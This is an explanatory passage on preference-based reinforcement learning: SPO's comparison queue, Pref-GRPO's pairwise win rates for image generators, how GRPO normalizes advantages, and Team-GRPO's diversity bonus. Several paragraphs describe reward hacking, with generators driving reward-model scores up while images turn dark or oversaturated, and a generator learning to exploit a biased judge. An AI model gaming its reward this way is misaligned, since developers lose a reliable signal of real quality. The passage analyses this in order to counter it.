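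For these tasks, the practical version of SPO needed a queue of only 10 to 100 recent attempts. It compares each new attempt with those in the queue and replaces the oldest one each time. With consistent preferences, SPO learned at least as fast as the continuously updated reward model. When the researchers reversed some of the judge's answers at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages noise over many similar attempts, whereas SPO scores each attempt using only its comparisons with the queue. The queue also works only when every attempt is at the same task, so a chatbot, whose prompts vary, has to write at least two answers to each prompt.

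*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to image generation. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of outputs for each prompt and calculates an advantage for each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages that output. When the reward came from a model that scored images one at a time, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to unnaturally dark images, and another led to such oversaturated colors that quality collapsed after about 160 steps.

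Wang and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation. Images for the same prompt often get nearly identical scores, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. They replaced the scores with each image's win rate against the other seven in its group, which spreads the rewards between 0 and 1.

This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too. If a judge ranks eight images without ties or cycles, their advantages always run from about −1.5 to 1.5, whether the images are nearly identical or very different. Win rates do remove the spacing of the original scores. When the scores themselves are the reward, a single image far from the rest can have an advantage of up to 2.6.

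One of their experiments separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of using a better judge. The researchers converted scores from UnifiedReward, which scores single images, into win rates within each group. They compared these with win rates from a model that evaluates two images together. Both benchmarks in the table measure how well images match their prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
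|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting the scores to win rates reduced the drift towards dark images, which supports the claim that win rates make training more stable. But the conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.9 of the 3.3 gained on GenEval. The rest came with the change of judge, so most of the measured improvement is evidence for judging images in pairs rather than for converting scores to win rates.

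Comparing all the pairs took a manageable amount of time. With eight images per group, calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for separate scores. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The method also tolerated some noise. Randomly reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench result from 69.46 to 67.92, still above the 63.62 from UnifiedReward scores.

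Recomputing win rates against new opponents doesn't change the judge. If the judge tends to pick oversaturated images, it will keep picking them, and a generator can still learn to exploit this. To rule this out, a developer has to check the results against people's preferences or another judge.

### What GRPO does with a win rate

GRPO makes some differences between reward models irrelevant. Subtracting the average removes any constant that a model adds to all its scores for a prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that with two outputs per prompt, the higher-scoring one always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, so only their order matters. A Siamese score and a predicted win rate would therefore train the generator identically whenever they rank the two outputs in the same order. With more than two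 outputs, the relative spacing of the scores also matters.

This applies only if there is a single reward. When several rewards are added together, a win rate from within the group gets too much weight relative to an ordinary score. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With ordinary scores, the average includes each output's own score, so in a group of $K$ outputs, subtracting it removes $1/K$ of that score. Win rates always average one half, so subtracting their average removes only a constant. The win rate's relative weight is therefore $K/(K-1)$ times what the developer intended, which is 14% too much in groups of eight and twice as much in groups of two.

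A diversity bonus is distorted in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer trains a generator on win rates, with two outputs per prompt, and adds a bonus when the outputs differ from each other. Both outputs get the same bonus, so subtracting the average cancels it, and the bonus does nothing to make the generator's answers more varied. Gao and colleagues show that in larger groups, a bonus based on pairs keeps less than half its proper weight.

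Their remedy, Team-GRPO, rewards each output for what it adds to the total reward of the whole group. This restores the diversity bonus, but it would make a within-group win rate useless. Every win for one output is a loss for another, so the group's total would always be the same and every output would get an advantage of zero. A developer who wants both quality and variety could use Team-GRPO for the diversity bonus and take the win rate from a fixed comparison group, though the generator may become too good for that group to remain a useful comparison.
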